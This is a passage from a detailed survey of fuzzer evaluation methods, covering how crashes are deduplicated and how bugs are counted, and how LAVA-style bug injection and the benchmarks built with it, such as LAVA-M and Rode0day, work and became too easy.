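| 4 | output, prepare, format, f | output, prepare, format, g | output, prepare, convert, its caller | 3 |

Comparing only the top two stack frames merges the two bugs, while comparing four counts the bug in `format` twice. Comparing three gives the right count, but only because both faulty functions happen to be third from the top.

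For some bugs, no stack depth gives the right count. *Igor* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes a bug in the programming language PHP that leaves a pointer with an invalid address. The program then crashes in one of two functions, depending on a format code in the input, so even a single frame splits this bug in two. The paper also shows two separate buffer overflows that a single frame would merge, because both crash while copying memory.

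Tools also differ in how many stack frames they compare. By default, the fuzzer CERT BFF compares five and Honggfuzz seven, while afl-collect, a tool for sorting AFL's crashes, compares the whole stack. Their counts of "unique crashes" are therefore not directly comparable. In *Semantic Crash Bucketing*, van Tonder, Kotheimer and Le Goues (2018) gave AFL, Honggfuzz and BFF crashing inputs for 21 known bugs and counted the duplicates each reported. For one bug in the text-based web browser w3m, AFL reported 103 duplicates, Honggfuzz 75 and BFF 25. For a buffer overflow in the networking tool Conntrackd, Honggfuzz reported 770 and the other two reported none. An overflow like this overwrites the stack itself, and Honggfuzz sometimes treats the overwritten data as evidence of a new bug.

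### Nine bugs in cxxfilt

Klees and colleagues measured how badly these rules overcount using cxxfilt, one of the programs on which they had compared AFL with AFLFast. Their cxxfilt trials had produced 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL classed as unique. Developers had already fixed most of the bugs behind these crashes in later versions of the program.

Klees and colleagues found every later change to cxxfilt's source files and built a separate version of the program for each, 812 in all. They then ran every crashing input on every version, about 46 million runs in total. If an input stopped crashing the program at a certain version, they assigned it to the bug that version had fixed.

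This method could miscount bugs in two ways. A change may rearrange memory so that a faulty read no longer crashes the program, although the fault is still there. To catch such faults, they built every version with AddressSanitizer and a second sanitizer for undefined behaviour, and treated any report from either as a crash. A single change may also fix several bugs at once, so they read every change that had stopped a crash. They had to split only one, a batch of updates imported from another copy of the code, which they divided into five fixes.

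Nine bugs remained:

| Bug | Crashing inputs | Stack hashes (three frames) | Hashes also found elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 | 40 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 232 | 15 | 14 |
| A | 228 | 9 | 7 |
| C | 106 | 24 | 3 |
| I | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Another 98 inputs still crashed the newest version. Four more stopped crashing the program after changes that, as far as Klees and colleagues could see, should have made no difference.

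AFL's rule counted nine bugs as about 57,000 unique crashes, or more than 6,000 per bug. This ratio somewhat overstates AFL's error because it pools all the trials, while AFL removes duplicates only within a trial. But a typical AFL trial on cxxfilt still reported more than 500 crashes, and no trial found more than eight of the bugs, so the count for a typical trial was more than 60 times too high.

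Stack hashes did much better, with 595 hashes for the nine bugs (including four for the unexplained inputs), or about 66 per bug. But they also gave different bugs the same hash, which is arguably worse than overcounting. Klees and colleagues report that about 16 percent of hashes were not unique to one bug, but this figure seems to count a shared hash once for every bug it appears under. If each hash is counted only once, at most about 10 percent of those in their table were shared. Both of bug G's hashes also belonged to other crashes, so a researcher who relied on stack hashes could have discarded both inputs as duplicates and missed the bug.

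Bugs B, D and E account for 98 percent of the crashes assigned to the nine bugs, and both fuzzers found all three in every trial. The number of crashes in a trial therefore mostly reflects how many different routes the fuzzer took to bugs that both fuzzers found. AFLFast reported significantly more crashes than AFL (p = 10⁻¹⁰) but found only slightly more bugs per trial, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.066).

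A p-value of 0.066 is close to the usual threshold, so AFLFast may be a little better at finding bugs in cxxfilt. The experiment shows that its large lead in crashes was very weak evidence that it finds more bugs. It also suggests that researchers need more trials if they count bugs, since the trials differed by only a few bugs. Klees and colleagues ran this experiment on just one program, and the degree of overcounting probably varies a lot between programs.

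### What counts as one bug

In the cxxfilt experiment, each minimal fix counts as one bug. The fix has to be minimal because, as van Tonder and colleagues point out, making the program exit immediately would stop every crash, and all the bugs would count as one.

Even with small, sensible fixes, the bug count can depend on where the developer puts them. *Evaluating Directed Fuzzers* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) discusses CVE-2016-4492, a vulnerability in cxxfilt. One function reads a number from the input and can return a negative value. Two places in the program then use this number as a position in an array without checking it. The developer added a check in both places, so Kim and colleagues count two bugs, although they share a CVE number. If the developer had instead made the first function reject negative numbers, that single change would have stopped both crashes, and Kim and colleagues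 would have counted one bug under the same definition.

Some inputs trigger two bugs. Kim and colleagues found an input that made one function in cxxfilt call itself until the stack overflowed. After they applied the fix for that bug, the input caused a similar overflow in a different function. The program still crashed, so under a simple test the input would appear unrelated to the first bug. In the cxxfilt experiment, where each version contains all the earlier fixes, such an input would count only towards whichever of the two bugs developers fixed last. Van Tonder and colleagues think that most inputs from fuzzers trigger a single bug, so this may not happen often.

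Without a fix, the definition can't show whether the 98 inputs that still crashed cxxfilt come from one bug or ten, so it is most useful for old versions of well-maintained programs.

These ambiguities might change the total from nine bugs to eight or 12, but they could not raise it to 595 or 57,000, so the definition is good enough to show that the two common rules overcount.

### Triage errors with directed fuzzers

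Small ambiguities in matching crashes to bugs matter more for a directed fuzzer, which tries to reach one chosen place in a program, for example to reproduce a reported bug. Researchers usually judge such a fuzzer by how long it takes to trigger a particular bug, so they have to decide which crashes that bug caused. A mistake in this step, known as triage, affects the whole result.

Kim and colleagues tested five directed fuzzers on 12 bugs, running each combination 160 times for up to 24 hours. One of the bugs, CVE-2016-9831, is in a program that reads Flash files. It takes a number from the file and steps through an array that many times without checking the array's size. Depending on how memory is laid out, the program may crash on any of several lines, but the original bug report mentions only one. The median time to find the bug, in seconds, depended on which lines the researchers accepted:

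| Crashes accepted | AFLGo | Beacon | WindRanger | SelectFuzz | DAFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The line in the bug report | 1,418 | 1,069 | 487 | 1,777 | 1,218 |
| Four lines of the same function | 167 | 177 | 174 | 218 | 103 |
| Two more lines in the calling function | 159 | 155 | 155 | 200 | 93 |

Under the strictest rule, WindRanger was more than twice as fast as any other fuzzer and DAFL came third. When the researchers also accepted crashes at the other lines, DAFL was clearly the fastest. Kim and colleagues think all these crashes come from the same bug, but someone following the official description could reasonably have used the strict rule.

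Checking crashes against a fix doesn't solve the problem if the fix is incomplete. Developers needed two patches to repair CVE-2016-4491, another bug in cxxfilt. When Kim and colleagues used only the first patch to identify the bug, DAFL seemed to find it in 63 of 160 runs and the other four fuzzers in at most 16 each. When the same runs were checked against both patches, DAFL fell from first to last, with 71 runs that found the bug compared with at least 158 for each of the others.

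Readers of published comparisons usually can't check for such errors. Kim and colleagues reviewed 14 papers on directed fuzzers. Nine named their triage method, and only five described it in enough detail to repeat. They recommend publishing the whole triage procedure and using test programs with an explicit check for each bug.

### Better ways to group crashes

Researchers have tried to get closer to the cause of a crash than a stack hash does. Van Tonder and colleagues imitate the definition directly by generating rough fixes. For example, if a program crashes because it used a null pointer (an address that points to nothing), their tool finds the variable responsible and inserts a check just before the crash so that the program exits cleanly instead. It then groups all the crashes that this check prevents. The developer of the database SQLite fixed one such bug much earlier in the program,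 by handling an error that the code had ignored, but the rough fix prevented nearly all the same crashes.

For 19 of the 21 bugs, the rough fixes removed every duplicate that the developers' fixes removed. They left one of AFL's 754 duplicates and two of Honggfuzz's 1,037. Generating and checking a fix took 18 seconds on average.

The test was easier than real fuzzing in some respects. Van Tonder and colleagues made their inputs by mutating a known crash for each bug. Their tool handles only null pointers and buffer overflows, and 18 of the 21 bugs involved null pointers. Someone must write a new template for each new kind of bug. Van Tonder and colleagues mostly measured duplicates, but they did check that the rough fixes merged no bugs in SQLite and w3m, the two programs with several bugs each.

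Igor, the tool by Jiang and colleagues, needs no templates. A fuzzer looks for inputs that run new code, so its crashing inputs tend to run a lot of code unrelated to the bug. Igor therefore fuzzes each crashing input again, this time keeping the variants that still crash but run less code. It then represents the path of each shortened run as a graph and groups similar graphs. Jiang and colleagues started from about 254,000 crashing inputs for 39 bugs in ten programs, and tested Igor on a sample of 5,531. It produced 48 groups, whereas other leading methods overestimated the number of bugs at least tenfold.

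Igor scored lower when Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues (2025) tested it in *GPTrace* on data from the same collection. Both papers use the F-measure, which is 100 when the groups of crashes match the bugs exactly. On the nine programs named in both papers, Igor averaged about 93 in its developers' evaluation and 69 in the later one. The two teams may have sampled the crashes or configured the tool differently.

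Herter and colleagues' own method uses a language model. For each crash, GPTrace sends the stack trace and the AddressSanitizer report to a model that converts text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, such that similar texts get similar numbers. It then groups crashes whose numbers are close together. They tested this on more than 300,000 crashes from 50 bugs in 14 programs:

| Method | What it compares | Purity | Inverse purity | F-measure |
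|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTrace | Embeddings of crash reports | 98 | 94 | 94 |
| DeFault | Code associated with crashing | 82 | 97 | 82 |
| Crashwalk | Hash of the whole stack | 98 | 69 | 76 |
| Igor | Graphs of shortened runs | 78 | 83 | 72 |

Purity is the percentage of crashes that belong to the most common bug in their group, so it falls when a method puts different bugs in the same group. Inverse purity is the percentage of crashes that are in the group with the most crashes from their bug, so it falls when a method splits one bug across several groups. The F-measure combines the two. GPTrace merged bugs about as rarely as stack hashing did and split them much less. On average, Crashwalk created about 25 extra groups for each bug, while GPTrace created fewer than one.

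The comparison probably favors GPTrace slightly. Crashwalk hashes the whole stack, which is the setting most likely to split one bug into several groups. Herter and colleagues rebuilt DeFault from its published description because its code was unavailable. They also acknowledge that the language model has probably seen information about these well-known programs in training. Four of the programs had only one bug each, so a method that put every crash in one group would score 100 on them. On xmllint, a tool for checking XML files, GPTrace made 22 groups for eight bugs and scored 68, while variants of GPTrace that put all the crashes in one group scored 74.

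The last result points to a weakness in the scores. They give each crash equal weight, so a bug with very few crashes hardly affects them. If a method had merged bug G in cxxfilt with another bug, its purity would have fallen by less than 0.01 percentage points, but a researcher counting bugs would have found eight instead of nine. A score of 94 is good enough to help a developer sort through thousands of crashes, but it doesn't show that GPTrace would count bugs accurately in a comparison of fuzzers, where the result often depends on rare bugs.

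Other recent systems use language models for more of the work. *Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (2025) trains language models on stack traces to match new crash reports with old ones, and reports better rankings of likely duplicates than earlier methods. In *Automatic, Expressive, and Scalable Fuzzing with Stitching* (2026), a language-model agent shortens each crashing test, writes a report on the likely cause, and compares that report with its earlier ones to find duplicates.

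Related research tries to explain crashes instead of grouping them. AURORA, a tool by Blazytko, Schlögel and colleagues, mutates a crashing input into many similar ones, then looks for program behaviour that distinguishes the inputs that still cause a crash from those that don't. *KernelRCA* traces the chain of instructions that leads to memory corruption in the Linux kernel, and diagnosed 54 real cases. A correct explanation would show whether two crashes share a cause, but finding one takes much more analysis than comparing a few function names.

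Simple signatures therefore remain in use. In *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1*, Sheng, Kezic and colleagues (2026) test how many distinct crashes AI models can cause, and identify each crash by the type of fault and up to three function names. They accept that one bug may be counted several times, because working out the cause of every crash by hand would be impractical.

### How ClusterFuzz groups crashes

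ClusterFuzz, Google's system for running fuzzers at scale, has to sort crashes before anyone has fixed them. Its *Glossary* defines a "crash state" as a signature made from the stack trace and used to remove duplicates. In 2022, a maintainer described the rule as a heuristic based on the top three stack frames.

The maintainer was replying to a complaint from a developer of Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code. In *Unique bugs deduplicated into the same issue*, alexcrichton (2022) reported that ClusterFuzz had merged two completely different bugs. Both bugs made the program fail a check that two values were equal. Wasmtime is written in Rust, where a failed check passes through several layers of standard error-handling code, so the first ten or so stack frames were similar. Another maintainer explained that ClusterFuzz already skips most of these frames, but had then used the text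 of the error message, which was the same for both.

The maintainers hesitated to make the rule stricter because it would separate other crashes that do share a cause and send developers more duplicate reports. alexcrichton instead proposed changing Rust's fuzzing library to put a harness-specific function on the stack. A maintainer warned that this could also create duplicates, since several harnesses for one project often hit the same bug and each might then produce its own report.

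Merging two bugs does less harm in this setting than in an experiment. Herter and colleagues note that fuzzing and fixing alternate, so a bug hidden behind another is likely to reappear after developers fix the first one. Nobody fixes bugs during a 24-hour trial, so the hidden bug is missing from the count.

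## Injected bugs: LAVA and the corpora built with it

Researchers who plant bugs in a program know how many they added, so they can calculate what share a fuzzer misses. They can also make each bug print its own number when an input triggers it, so they don't have to guess how many crashes share a cause. But it is difficult to make planted bugs as hard to find as the ones programmers make by accident.

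### The Cyber Grand Challenge programs

The first widely used set came from the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for fully automatic hacking systems. DARPA, a US military research agency, ran the contest, which ended in 2016. The contest's programmers wrote small network services and deliberately left exploitable bugs in them. Published counts of the programs range from 131 to 296. The 131 that Hazimeh and colleagues list contain 590 bugs, an average of 4.5 per program, and every bug comes with a proof of vulnerability, an input that triggers it.

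Stortz (2016), in *The difference between block-based fuzzing and AFL*, called the set "a perfect shooting gallery" for comparing fuzzers, because its services imitate real ones, though often with simplified protocols. But the programs in the qualifying round averaged only 1,774 lines of code, and many exchange simple text commands, so they give little evidence of how well a fuzzer explores large programs. The contest's operating system also had no files, while most fuzzers are for programs that read them.

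The set also has no mechanism for identifying which planted bug caused a crash, as Hazimeh and colleagues point out, so researchers still have to sort the crashes. Results are hard to compare because fuzzer developers tested on different parts of the set. Driller's developers used 126 programs, VUzzer's used 63 and Steelix's used 17. Because people wrote each program and its bugs by hand, nobody could easily replace the set once fuzzers had become good at it.

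### How LAVA adds a bug

In *LAVA* (2016), Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues introduced Large-scale Automated Vulnerability Addition (LAVA), which automatically adds bugs to existing C programs. Until then, researchers who wanted known bugs mostly had to collect old ones from real software or use collections of artificial programs. Collecting old bugs was slow, and one team had needed about six months to document 14 of them. The largest artificial collection, Juliet, had 86,864 test programs, but each was short and simple.

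Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues set five requirements for the bugs in a test set:

1. They are cheap and numerous, so that researchers can throw a set away and make another.
2. They occur at every stage of a program's run, and not just near the start.
3. The surrounding code has branches and data flows typical of real programs.
4. Each bug comes with an input that triggers it.
5. Only a very small fraction of possible inputs trigger it, since otherwise simply running the program would reveal it.

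The obvious way to add bugs is to remove safeguards from a program's code, for instance by replacing a function that limits how much text it copies with one that doesn't. When Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues tried this on bash, a program that runs typed commands, it crashed immediately. Other such changes might have no effect, and it is hard to tell which input, if any, would reach the new fault.

LAVA instead starts from an input that the program already handles correctly. It runs the program on this input under taint analysis, which gives every input byte a label and follows the labels as the program copies and combines values. At any point in the run, LAVA can therefore tell which input bytes a variable depends on. It looks for variables with three properties:

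- **Dead:** the bytes behind the variable have decided few or no branches, so changing them doesn't send the program down another path.
- **Uncomplicated:** the variable is a direct copy of input bytes, or nearly so.
- **Available:** the program holds the value in memory at that point.

Anyone who controls the input can set such a variable to any value without otherwise affecting the run. LAVA then looks for an attack point, a later place in the run where a wrong value could corrupt memory. In the first version, the attack point was always an argument to a function call. Finally, LAVA adds code that brings the variable to the attack point and misuses it there, but only if a condition called the guard is met, which requires the variable to equal a particular four-byte constant.

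Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues illustrate the method with a function called foo. It takes three numbers from the input (a, b and n) and two memory addresses (a source s and a destination d). It adds a and b to get c, and stops unless a equals a certain constant. A loop then runs n times, each time adding a character from the source to c. Finally, foo copies n + c bytes from the source to the destination.

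| Variable | Input bytes | Depth of calculation | Branches decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0–3 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 4–7 | 0 | 0 |
| n | 8–11 | 0 | n |
| c, after the loop | 0–7 | n + 1 | 1 (through a) |

Changing a would make the function stop early, changing n would change the number of loops, and c is the result of a long calculation. Only b is both dead and uncomplicated, and it is still available when foo calls the copying function, memcpy. LAVA therefore changes the destination in that call from d to this:

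`d + (b == 0x6c617661) * b`

In C, the comparison in brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. For almost every input, LAVA therefore adds zero to the address, and the program works as before. But if bytes 4 to 7 match the constant, which spells "lava" in ASCII, the destination moves by about 1.8 billion bytes, and the program tries to write far outside its buffer. Only one of the roughly 4.3 billion (2³²) possible values of b has this effect.

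In real programs, the variable and the attack point are often far apart, so LAVA saves the value in one place and fetches it in another. One of its bugs is in `file`, a Unix program that identifies file types. LAVA saves the first four bytes of the input in one source file and uses them in another. To trigger the bug, LAVA takes a file that the program normally recognises and replaces its first four bytes with "lava".

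Measuring which bytes are dead works better than trusting a format's documentation. The specification for Linux program files marks bytes 10 to 16 as unused, but the `file` program used them to decide several branches.

### How many bugs LAVA can make

LAVA compiles each modified program and runs it on the original input and on the altered one. It accepts the bug if the altered input causes a memory crash. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues tested 2,000 random candidates in each of four programs, using a single input file per program to find them:

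| Program | Lines of C | Candidate bugs | Confirmed out of 2,000 | Seconds per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| file | 10,809 | 17,518 | 774 (38.7%) | 16 |
| readelf | 21,052 | 276,367 | 1,064 (53.2%) | 354 |
| bash | 98,871 | 447,645 | 192 (9.6%) | 153 |
| tshark | 2,186,252 | 1,240,777 | 354 (17.7%) | 542 |

The original inputs never caused a crash. If the untested candidates work as often as the tested ones, these four programs could hold roughly 400,000 bugs. The success rate was highest, at about 52 percent, for variables that were almost direct copies of dead bytes. It was still about 12 percent when the bytes had influenced more than a thousand branches.

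Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues reach these enormous totals by counting every pairing of a variable with an attack point as a separate bug, since a tool would have to reason about each pair differently. The 1.2 million candidates in tshark, which analyses network traffic, come from 9,853 variables and only 1,037 attack points, so each attack point appears in about 1,200 candidates on average.

Despite their number, the bugs were also concentrated in a small part of the code, because LAVA can only use code that runs on the input it starts from. With one input per program, the candidate bugs involved only two of readelf's 12 source files and fewer than a tenth of tshark's. More inputs would presumably spread the bugs more widely, but every bug would still lie on a path that some known input already takes.

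### The first measured miss rates

Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues built two test sets and tried them on a coverage-guided fuzzer and a symbolic execution tool. They withheld the tools' names because they considered the test preliminary. The first set, LAVA-1, has 69 bugs in the file program, each in its own copy. Most of these bugs have a looser guard than the one in foo, so that any value within a certain range triggers them. Each tool had five hours per bug. The numbers found below follow from the percentages in the paper:

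| Values that trigger the bug | Chance for a random value | Bugs | Found by fuzzer | Found by symbolic execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| 2⁷ | 1 in 34 million | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2¹⁴ | 1 in 262,144 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 2²¹ | 1 in 2,048 | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| 2²⁸ | 1 in 16 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Two-part trigger | at most 1 in 65,536 | 10 | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, two bytes must match a constant, and two others set the size of the overflow, which must be large enough to do damage.

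The fuzzer found most of the bugs with large ranges and almost none with small ones, as expected of a tool that mostly guesses. The range made no clear difference to symbolic execution. A solver can compute one exact value about as easily as any value in a range, and Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues think the symbolic execution tool was limited by how deep into the program it could get. This explanation is plausible but weakly supported, with only six bugs found in total.

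The second set, LAVA-M, puts many bugs into each program at once, which is closer to how people use fuzzers. It consists of four small Unix utilities. Looser guards caused the bugs to interfere with each other, so every bug in LAVA-M needs one exact four-byte value. Each tool ran for five hours on each program:

| Program | Planted bugs | Found by fuzzer | Found by symbolic execution | Found by either |
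|---|---|---|---|---|
| who | 2,136 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| md5sum | 57 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| base64 | 44 | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| uniq | 28 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 2,265 | 16 | 27 | 41 |

Together the tools missed more than 98 percent of the bugs, which a comparison on ordinary software could not have shown.

But the total depends heavily on `who`, a program that lists logged-in users. It has 94 percent of the bugs because it reads a file format with many unused fields, which gave LAVA plenty of dead bytes to work with. Knowing how many bugs there are doesn't help much if most are variants of one bug in one program. Symbolic execution leads the fuzzer 27 to 16 across all four programs, but the fuzzer leads 16 to 9 without `who`.

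The bug totals were also not quite exact. LAVA sometimes introduced other faults, such as using memory the program had already released, and the tools found some of these. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues had to remove the accidental faults and repeat the runs. When Hazimeh and colleagues later tested AFL++ on LAVA-M, it triggered 48 bugs in base64 and 29 in uniq, more than the official totals of 44 and 28.

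### How LAVA-M became too easy

LAVA-M was convenient because each bug prints its number when triggered, and the benchmark quickly became popular. Of the 150 papers in Schloegel and colleagues' 2024 audit, *SoK*, 26 used LAVA-M and eight used the Cyber Grand Challenge programs.

Almost all of its difficulty came from the four-byte guard. The guard is a magic value, so a coverage-guided fuzzer normally gets no sign of progress when it has three of the four bytes right. The Steelix paper (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2017) contrasts two toy programs that look for the word "MAZE". The first checks all four characters in a single step, which leaves 256⁴, or 2³², combinations to search. The second checks them one at a time, like the "HI!" program in libFuzzer's manual, so a fuzzer that knows which bytes to change needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 guesses.

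A compiler can turn the first program into the second automatically. *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations* announced such a tool, laf-intel, in August 2016, a few months after LAVA appeared. It rewrites integer comparisons so that AFL can find the constant by itself. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues had noted that comparing the bytes one at a time would make their bugs easier for fuzzers to find. They recommended a variety of guards for a full evaluation, but LAVA-M used only one kind.

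An even simpler method is to look up the constants in the compiled program. The guard compares the input with a number, so that number must appear there. In *Fuzzing with AFL is an Art* (2016), Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who blogs as moyix, investigated what helps AFL find a LAVA bug and suggested extracting the program's constants. AFL accepts a dictionary, which is a list of values to insert into inputs, and a short script can fill it with every constant in the program. The fuzzer then only has to put the right constant in the right place.

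By 2018, published fuzzers were reporting very high scores on LAVA-M. Angora, the fuzzer in *Efficient Fuzzing by Principled Search* (2018), found 1,541 bugs in the program `who`, where the fuzzer first tested on LAVA-M had found none in five hours. Dolan-Gavitt, writing as moyix, then tested how well older tools could do with simple tricks in *Of Bugs and Baselines*. With a dictionary and one hour per program, ordinary AFL found nearly all the injected bugs in `base64`, `md5sum` and `uniq`. Apart from Angora, the published tools did no better.

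The `who` program took more effort. By default, AFL first tries every dictionary entry systematically, and after 24 hours it had finished only 12 percent of that stage. When Dolan-Gavitt skipped the stage, added the dictionary and split the comparisons, AFL found 1,731 of the 2,136 bugs, or 81 percent. All the configurations together found 93.7 percent.

These were single runs, so they can't rank the configurations reliably, but the change from almost nothing to almost everything is too large to be chance. Angora had needed only 45 minutes for the program who, so it may have been the better tool. But LAVA-M scores could no longer establish this, because a new fuzzer might score well through real progress or just a better way of matching constants. Dolan-Gavitt concluded that the set's "shelf life" was nearly over and that its makers had misjudged how hard it was.

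Changing the seed helped too. The official seed for md5sum, a program that verifies checksums, lists 20 files, and md5sum has to process all of them on every run. With a seed that listed one small file, AFL could run more than ten times as many inputs per second.

Hazimeh and colleagues found another problem when they compared LAVA-M with Magma, their own set of real bugs. In LAVA-M's version of the program `who`, only 5.3 percent of the compiler instructions came from the original program, and the rest were planted. On average, the fuzzers spent 42.9 percent of their time on `who` running planted code, so the test largely measured how well they explored LAVA's additions instead of the original program.

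They ran seven fuzzers on LAVA-M, ten times each for 24 hours:

| Fuzzer | base64 | md5sum | uniq | who |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFL++ | 48 | 40 | 29 | 819 |
| Honggfuzz | 33 | 29 | 13 | 750 |
| AFL | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| FairFuzz | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| SymCC-AFL | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| MOpt | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AFLFast | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Hazimeh and colleagues attribute the gap to the special methods AFL++ and Honggfuzz have for matching constants. That doesn't explain the result for SymCC-AFL, which uses symbolic execution and should be able to solve such comparisons. Still, AFL++ is unlikely to be hundreds of times better than MOpt at finding bugs in general, since MOpt was one of the two strongest fuzzers on the real bugs in Magma.

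### Harder bugs in the Rode0day competition

Rode0day was a recurring competition that gave entrants new programs with planted bugs, most of them made with improved versions of LAVA. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) tested whether planted bugs are a good substitute for "organic" ones, which developers make by accident. They ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs, 16 from Rode0day and the four from LAVA-M. The experiments took 733,000 hours of processor time, and trials lasted from one to 28 days.

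Newer versions of LAVA can pass the triggering value through the program's functions instead of storing it in one global store. They can also combine three values from the input. For example, a bug might trigger only if x × y − z equals a certain constant, so a fuzzer that has the constant in its dictionary shouldn't be able to trigger the bug just by pasting it into the input.

In practice, it often can. Bundt and colleagues examined a bug of this type in tcpdump, another program that analyses network traffic. Several fuzzers had solved the equation by setting one of the values to 1 and another to 0. With y = 1 and z = 0, for instance, x only has to equal the constant, which makes the bug as simple as one from LAVA-M. Angora typically found it in about 100 seconds and QSYM, a fuzzer that includes symbolic execution, in a little over two hours. AFL found it only in the seven-day trials, after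 a median of about three days.

Most Rode0day bugs still had the old kind of guard, and here the dictionary helped a lot. In the 24-hour experiments, AFL found 15 of 861 bugs (about 2 percent) without a dictionary and 655 (76 percent) with one. The percentages printed in the paper don't quite match its counts. QSYM found the most bugs on ten of the 16 Rode0day targets.

Bundt and colleagues divided the targets into easy and hard ones. The median time to find a bug was about one minute for LAVA-M's easy targets, four minutes for Rode0day's easy targets, and only around three hours even for Rode0day's hard targets. The improvements to LAVA had made its bugs harder to find, but fuzzers could still find most of them well within an ordinary 24-hour run.

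### The organic bugs nobody found

Three of the Rode0day targets also contained at least 50 publicly reported organic bugs. No fuzzer found any of them, even in the 28-day trials.

This comparison was unfair to the fuzzers, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds that organic bugs are much harder to find. LAVA's bugs crash a program without help from AddressSanitizer, so Bundt and colleagues didn't use it. Most of the organic bugs are hard to notice without it, so a fuzzer could have triggered one without detecting it. They also ran tcpdump with the competition's command-line options. All 17 of its organic bugs for which they had triggering inputs need different options, so no fuzzer could have reached them. The fuzzers had a fair chance of finding far fewer than 50 organic bugs.

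Fuzzing can also find some of the bugs. Academic fuzzers originally discovered the organic bugs in two of the three programs. In a separate experiment on FuzzBench, improved versions of AFL++ and Honggfuzz found three of the four organic bugs in the file program overall, but only occasionally and never more than one in a 24-hour trial.

The locations of the bugs are better evidence. Bundt and colleagues defined a program's main path as the edges that fuzzers typically reach within an hour. Of the 204 planted bugs in the three programs, 172 were on this path or one edge away from it, including every bug in the file program. This follows from LAVA's design, which puts bugs in code that a known input already reaches.

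Organic bugs can be much further away. Bundt and colleagues ran the inputs that trigger known bugs in SQLite, a database program, and recorded which blocks of code were executed. Every fuzzer had missed the same 34 percent of those blocks. In the file program, the fuzzers had reached all but 13 of 1,831 such blocks. But two of its four bugs cause crashes even without AddressSanitizer, and to trigger either one, a fuzzer has to get through at least two functions off the main path.

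The organic bugs are not a random sample either. Google had been fuzzing the file program continuously for years, so developers had presumably already fixed most of the easy bugs, leaving the ones that earlier fuzzers missed. LAVA's bugs may therefore be closer in difficulty to bugs in new, untested software than to bugs in the well-tested programs that Bundt and colleagues examined. Their results show that a high score on planted bugs doesn't predict success on well-tested programs, but they don't show how much harder the average organic bug is than the average planted one.

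### What injection is still good for

Bundt and colleagues advise against using LAVA-M or the easier Rode0day programs in future evaluations. Schloegel and colleagues report in *SoK* that researchers now generally advise against artificial bugs, and that recent papers often include LAVA-M only for comparison with older results. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for fuzzers that test the software inside devices, however, describes the representativeness of planted bugs as still under debate.

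Injection provides a known number of bugs to measure against and a supply of new ones, both of which are hard to get otherwise. LAVA's developers wanted test sets that people could use briefly and then discard, but researchers wasted the supply of new bugs by using the same four programs for years. Any fixed set is prone to overfitting to some extent, and *Building Sound Evaluation Practices for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* lists it as a weakness of sets with real bugs as well as those with planted ones.

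New bugs solve only part of this problem. They stop a developer from tuning a fuzzer to particular answers, but the developer can still tune it to the way the injection tool makes bugs. A dictionary of constants works on any program that LAVA has modified using its original guard, even one nobody has seen before. AFL with a dictionary still found most of the bugs in the Rode0day programs, which were new to the entrants.

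Planted bugs are more useful for testing a specific ability. The LAVA-1 results show how a fuzzer's success falls as the range of triggering values shrinks, which would be very hard to measure with real bugs because they differ in many other ways. Bundt and colleagues suggest using this kind of injection to find out which conditions defeat fuzzers that include symbolic execution. Such results can be informative even if the bugs are unrealistic, as long as nobody treats them as an estimate of how many real bugs a fuzzer would find.

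Some researchers still use injected bugs for general comparisons. *ELFuzz* (2025), for example, compares fuzzers on 4,052 bugs that a tool called FixReverter planted in three programs by undoing past fixes.

### Bugs written by language models

Language models can edit code in more varied ways than LAVA, so the bugs they inject might not all share one pattern. So far, researchers have mostly used these bugs to train or test other models rather than to compare fuzzers.

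The first systems worked on single functions. *AVIATOR* (2025) describes a chain of language-model agents that studies a harmless function, lists the safeguards that prevent a certain weakness, and uses real examples to rewrite the function so that it has that weakness. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025), agents write vulnerable functions and their fixes from scratch for types of weakness with too few real examples, and another agent reviews each pair. Fuzzers need a complete program to run, so neither kind of data is suitable for testing them directly.

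*Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) describes a test in which language models look for vulnerabilities that another model has added to code from GitHub. It warns that sudden changes in style might give the vulnerabilities away. Style wouldn't help an ordinary fuzzer, which finds bugs by running the program. The test also assumes that the original code had no vulnerabilities. If it did have some, a tool that finds one gets no credit for it.

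In *CyberForge*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) had language models add vulnerabilities to complete C and C++ projects, and checked the results by running them. All the projects came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, so they already had harnesses and sanitizers. A modified project had to pass all its existing tests, because a vulnerability that broke normal use would soon be noticed. The system also had to produce a proof of vulnerability that worked on the modified version but not on the original.

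It has two ways of choosing where to put a bug. In the first, it lists the functions that existing harnesses can reach and ranks them by how easily an input could trigger a fault there. A model then weakens one safety check, for instance by moving a limit by one, and is not allowed to add branches. LAVA, by contrast, adds a check for a magic value. In the second, agents look through the whole project, partly by searching for code that resembles functions with past vulnerabilities. This method produced 62 types of weakness, compared with 15 for the first.

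Out of 16,172 attempts, 1,034 passed every check, or about 6 percent. They cover 80 projects and 63 types of weakness. Lbath and colleagues tested which parts of the second method mattered:

| Version of the method | Compiled and passed the project's tests | Passed all checks |
|---|---|---|
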